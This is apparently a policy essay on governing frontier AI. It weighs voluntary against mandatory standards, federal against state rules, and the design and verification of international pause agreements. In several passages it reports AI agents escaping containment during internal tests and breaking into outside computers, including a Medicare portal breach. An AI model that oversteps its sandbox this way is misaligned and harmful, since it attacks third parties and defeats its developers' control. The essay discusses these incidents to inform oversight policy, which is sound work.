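Aviation offers the best precedent for testing standards voluntarily before making them law. In the early 1920s, American pilots needed no federal licence. Aircraft makers and airlines struggled to build a business while the public thought flying was dangerous, so they asked Congress to regulate them. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the federal government began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

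Aviation offers a more recent and clearer example of this sequence. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited airlines to try safety management systems, in which an airline looks for hazards in its own operations, records them and checks that its fixes worked. In 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The next year, Congress ordered the FAA to make the systems mandatory for airlines. The agency issued its rule in 2015 and gave airlines until 2018 to comply. By the time it issued the rule, it had years of experience from companies that had volunteered, so it could set a requirement it knew airlines could meet.

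The precedent supports voluntary trials, but under conditions that frontier AI doesn't meet. The voluntary programme supplemented compulsory rules. Throughout those 11 years, the FAA could ground an airline and had to certify every type of aircraft. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to prevent crashes, which kill their customers and attract wide publicity. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during an internal test, the developer may be the only one who knows. Eleven years is also a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

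Aviation is therefore a good guide for practices that companies are still learning to do well, such as measuring whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. But it gives little support for omitting the mandatory foundation of incident reports, investigations and the power to stop dangerous activities.

### When to turn a standard into a law

Supporters of voluntary standards should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to legislate, or they could postpone legislation indefinitely. The easiest condition to show is feasibility, which means that at least one developer has carried out the measure on a frontier model at a cost it could bear. For measures that involve judgment, independent assessors should also reach similar results when they examine the same company. Lastly, voluntary adoption should have stalled, with the remaining companies holding out because of the cost,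 not because they don't know how.

Incident reporting qualifies for a federal mandate now. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents voluntarily and say they would welcome a legal requirement to do so, while OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach shows how voluntary reporting can fail. Safety frameworks also qualify, provided that the law sets minimum content for them.

Whether compliance audits need a federal mandate is a close question. The White House accord is a convenient test of voluntary commitments, because its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If some of them have no auditor after that date, or if nobody can find out what the auditors were allowed to see, Congress will have good evidence that promises aren't enough. If all six have hired capable auditors and given them good access, a mandate will place little extra burden on those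 companies and will still bind developers that never signed.

The test verifiers use to weigh benefits against risks is not yet ready to be a basis for penalties. The government could first have two verifiers assess the same developer separately for a year or two and compare their conclusions.

A serious weakness of this approach is that, for the worst dangers, the clearest evidence that voluntary measures have failed would be the catastrophe itself. Small escapes and near misses, several of which happened in 2026, have to count as evidence too. Minimum containment standards should therefore not wait for perfect agreement among assessors. Congress could set a basic standard now and require officials to revise it each year.

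### One national rule or fifty

A national rule can remove the lead cost among American companies because none of them can gain on the others by skipping the measure. Suppose company A in the earlier two-company example trains its models in a state that requires the measure and company B trains elsewhere. If the state's law reaches only A, A loses $25 million by complying alone and has a reason to move. The governor, knowing this, may weaken the law to keep A in the state. A federal law would bind both companies wherever they trained.

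A federal mandate has the greatest advantage over state law for measures inside the company, such as containment during training, and for any compulsory delay before release. A state can require everyone who sells a model there to obey its rules, but it has less power over a training run in another state. If only one state made developers wait 60 days, they could release the model in the other 49 first.

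For disclosure, the case for a single rule is much weaker. A company can write one framework that satisfies the strictest state and publish it everywhere. Only three states have passed detailed frontier safety laws, and the three are similar. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, but those cover AI of every kind. OpenAI has adapted to state legislation with what it calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws lead towards a national standard. If more states copy these laws, companies will face something close to one rule without an act of Congress.

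A federal floor, which sets a minimum but lets states require more, is a compromise between these positions. Developers would not fall behind American competitors by meeting the federal minimum, since all of them would have to meet it. Above the minimum, state rules would still differ, and companies that want a single set of rules may feel that they have given up a lot for very little. Anthropic already accepts this compromise to some extent, since it opposes preempting state laws unless the federal law at least matches the standards in its own proposal.

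State laws have also been useful as a test. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk come from state laws, and its annual audit comes from Illinois. California's first incident summary in 2027 and the Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will show whether outsiders learn anything useful from redacted reports.

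## When rivals are in other countries

A federal law could bind every frontier developer in the United States, but it would not apply to a training run in Beijing or Paris. For some safety measures, this hardly matters. If American law makes OpenAI contain its agents, Australia's Medicare portal is safer from those agents whatever Chinese developers do. Other measures lose much of their value if a foreign developer goes ahead with what an American company has held back.

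### What one country can secure alone

| Measure | What one country gains by acting alone | What foreign developers can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Containment during training and testing | Its developers' agents break into fewer computers | Nothing, though foreign agents can still escape |
| External audit and incident reporting | Officials learn how its own developers fail | Nothing |
| Security of weights held at home | Thieves find its best models harder to copy | Nothing |
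| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Its models refuse dangerous requests | Attackers can switch to a foreign model once one is good enough |
| Limits on releasing dangerous open-weight models | Its developers don't give attackers a dangerous model | A foreign developer can release a similar model |
| Limits on speed | Its developers have more time for safety research | Foreign developers can catch up and create dangers of their own |

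The measures in the first three rows of the table barely weaken a country's position against foreign rivals. Audits and incident reports hardly delay a release, and securing model weights helps a country keep its lead, since a stolen copy would let a foreign developer catch up at once. Fear of losing to China is therefore a poor reason to reject any of these measures.

A national legislature may still require too little of its developers, because countries can underinvest in protecting foreigners for the same reason that companies underinvest in protecting strangers. Australian taxpayers, for example, paid for the response to the Medicare breach, and they have no vote in Congress. Australia is writing its own rules, but it can't inspect a data centre in California without the consent of the company or the American government.

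### How long a one-sided limit helps

The value of acting alone on the last two measures depends on how far behind other countries are. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese. If Congress banned American companies from publishing the weights of a model as capable as today's best, a foreign developer could publish something similar about four months later. Users could then remove its refusals, as they already do with other open-weight models.

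The four-month estimate is rough because it is based on general capability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. The delay is useful if software companies use it to fix flaws that the new model can find. It helps much less against biological misuse, since nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

A lead can last longer than its length suggests if the leader stops completely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does its own research at speed a. It also closes a share δ of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up in

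T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. In the main example, a six-month lead therefore lasts 12 months. With δ and a chosen to fit that case, the formula makes a four-month lead last about 5.7 months. The six and 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the example implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share that nobody has measured.

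Slowing down erodes the leader's advantage less than stopping does. In the same model, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 0.9% and still never lose its lead. If it cut that share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Under these assumptions, not every slowdown would give China the lead, though a follower that relied less on the leader would catch up sooner.

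The follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe, so staying ahead doesn't make the world safe. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

For the first year, the leader gets almost all the benefit by pausing alone. After that, it needs the follower to pause too, or the follower overtakes it. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has finished developing its AI, perhaps because that country uses the AI to defend everyone. If the danger from the follower lasts until the follower has finished too, a joint pause of 24 months leaves the probability at 79%. In that case, a treaty that limited speed without improving the follower's safety work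 might achieve almost nothing.

In Gan's model, some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the global risk. They include a monthly cap on risk and a lag for models used in research, similar to the wait Amodei wants between generations. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up then.

### Why treaties with many members often ask for little

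No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose each of 20 countries can take a measure that costs it $10 billion and brings every country, including itself, $3 billion. If all 20 act, each gains $50 billion, but a country that acts alone loses $7 billion, so none acts alone. Three countries acting together would each get $9 billion for their $10 billion, which is still too little. Four would each get $12 billion and gain $2 billion. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop acting and all four would lose that gain. A fifth country would gain $5 billion by joining but $12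 billion by staying out. A treaty would therefore have only four members, even if there were 100 countries.

All 20 countries would adopt a measure that cost only $2 billion, because each would gain from it even if no other country adopted it. That is why a treaty with many members often requires little more than its members would have done anyway.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was an exception to this pattern. It cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because countries in the treaty restricted trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries outside it. In the example, suppose that an outsider loses $1 billion of trade for each country in the treaty. Joining costs it $7 billion on balance, so once eight other countries have joined, staying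 out costs it more than joining.

Trade restrictions don't help while the treaty has only a few members. The protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In the example, the minimum would be nine members. No country would have to act before the ninth joined, and after that no member would want to leave. From 1990, rich members also financed a fund that paid poorer members for the cost of switching to other chemicals.

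### Where AI resembles CFCs

The most advanced AI also depends on goods that a few countries control, especially advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those countries could refuse to sell to anyone outside an AI treaty. The United States already limits China's access to chips, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country could end the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining it, but China can't get the chips by adopting safety rules. The American controls may therefore slow China's developers, but they don't give them a reason to be careful.

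CFCs were easier to give up than frontier AI would be. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and American officials expected cutting CFCs to prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile even if no other country did the same. Secretly producing CFCs earned a country a little money, whereas secretly building a much stronger AI might give it a military advantage.

Cheating on CFCs also leaves traces in air samples all over the world, but discovery can be slow. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began rising again around 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and a year later another group traced much of it to eastern China. Anyone enforcing an AI treaty would need to detect cheating far sooner and couldn't rely on air samples to do it.

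### What inspectors could find

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace. Inspectors could count chips at the factory, compare the count with what each country declares, and visit the data centres. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a country would struggle to hide it for long.

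Research on better algorithms is much easier to hide because it needs relatively few chips. A data centre that serves customers can also run experiments, and nobody can tell from outside the building which of these its chips are doing. For secret projects, the paper therefore suggests protected channels for whistleblowers and research into lie detection. Both depend on people, and scientists have the most to fear from speaking out when their own government runs the project.

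The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, Plan A, relies on such inspections. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Developers would have to train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent. That openness could be a serious obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections revealing enough to prove compliance can also reveal enough to threaten a country's security.

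### When cheating pays

Detecting that a country has secretly broken an agreement to pause helps only if the other country still has time to respond. Gan imagines a pause in which each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2, in arbitrary units. If a cheating country is caught before it catches up, both countries go back to racing. With these values, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

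Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up with the leader. The table shows how this affects the monitoring an agreement needs. Its last column is calculated from Gan's formula.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average time to discovery that just deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
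| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In the example, the countries would pay for monitoring that finds a secret programme in 18 months on average. Faster detection would cost more than they gain from the pause, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement not worthwhile from the start. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can confirm it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. All of these periods are shorter than the 60 months that Plan A's pause would have to last.

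An agreement is even harder when the two countries have equal computing power. The follower would then catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the example's prices.

Just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive would still fail to catch 68% of cheats in time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. The agreement therefore depends on each government weighing the odds as the model assumes, and a government that expected AI to decide a war might not.

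Gan invented the model's values and assumed that being overtaken is decisive in itself. In one of the model's calculations, the leader observes a 36-month pause while a follower cheats from the first day, and the leader still finishes first. A treaty should not rely on the model's dates, but it should account for the reasoning behind them, that an inspection schedule adequate in the first year may be too slow in the third.

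*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty ran for 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. By month 24 of Gan's pause, a follower could catch up in less than six months, so a notice period would protect the leader only if inspectors could confirm that the follower was waiting for the period to end.

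### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no agreement of this kind, but they have begun to talk. In September 2026 they held their first discussion of AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

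On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no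 details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other, and the victim's government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. But two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

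Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. US federal law doesn't require such reports, and under the state laws companies report to state offices. Washington can't reliably warn Beijing about an escape if US companies don't have to report it to the federal government. Congress could pass a reporting law without an international agreement, and it would also make the channel with China more useful.

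More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation". An agency could set common test methods and collect incident reports without the United States or China, but it would need their cooperation to inspect most frontier training runs.

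### Market access as leverage

Countries without frontier developers still have customers that those developers want. In a Project Syndicate article summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union pool this influence. These countries would allow into their markets only models that had passed safety tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want them to arrive at the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 with a joint plan and clear limits on what frontier developers may do.

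This would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A developer might give up sales in South Africa, but would find it much harder to give up India, Japan and Europe as well. The first few countries to impose the condition would take the greatest risk, because their own businesses could lose access to the best models. A minimum-participation clause could help here too, by delaying the condition until countries representing a large enough share of sales had adopted it.

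European Union rules have long changed what companies do elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide when keeping separate versions of a product would cost more. Companies responded differently to the EU's 2018 privacy law. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere, while Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would fall under American privacy law instead.

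By this reasoning, tests and audits required in one country should also protect people in others. A company doesn't train a separate frontier model for each country, so if it has to fix a flaw before selling the model in Europe, Americans will probably get the fixed version too. An audit could also cover how the company contains its agents during training, which would protect people in countries that don't require audits. Waiting periods don't spread as well, because a company can release a model in the United States first and in Europe later. Tom's Hardware mentions complaints that the AI Act already delays new models for Europeans.

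Threatening to exclude a developer from a country's market has little effect if the developer gives its weights away, because it may earn almost nothing there and people there can still download the model. The US government could also retaliate on behalf of American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

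Middle powers can work with both the United States and China. The United States leads Pax Silica, a 26-member group on AI supply chains, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety. Countries with links to both groups could ask American and Chinese developers to pass the same tests.

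### Whether China would reciprocate

The usual objection to limits on the speed of AI development is that China would not keep to them. Mint describes the argument that a pause could not last because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Chinese developers have published less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies have.

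China already imposes binding duties on its AI developers, and in one respect it regulates them more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. No American law requires anything similar before release. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

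China's rules mostly serve other purposes, though. The chatbot rules concentrate on political content, privacy and consumer protection. They exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so they would not have covered internal tests like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has also set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

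Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust an American proposal. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for slower development was "very suspicious", since cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American companies. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are partly genuine. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so Chinese officials could easily see a joint limit on the speed of development as a way to keep that lead.

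All this makes it doubtful that China would slow down if the United States did, but nobody has tested this, because Washington has not offered to limit its own developers in return. Congress could make that offer by passing a waiting period that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one and inspectors can check both. The risk would be small, since American developers would lose nothing if China refused. The first agreement would probably have to cover only the largest training runs, because inspectors have the best chance of finding those.
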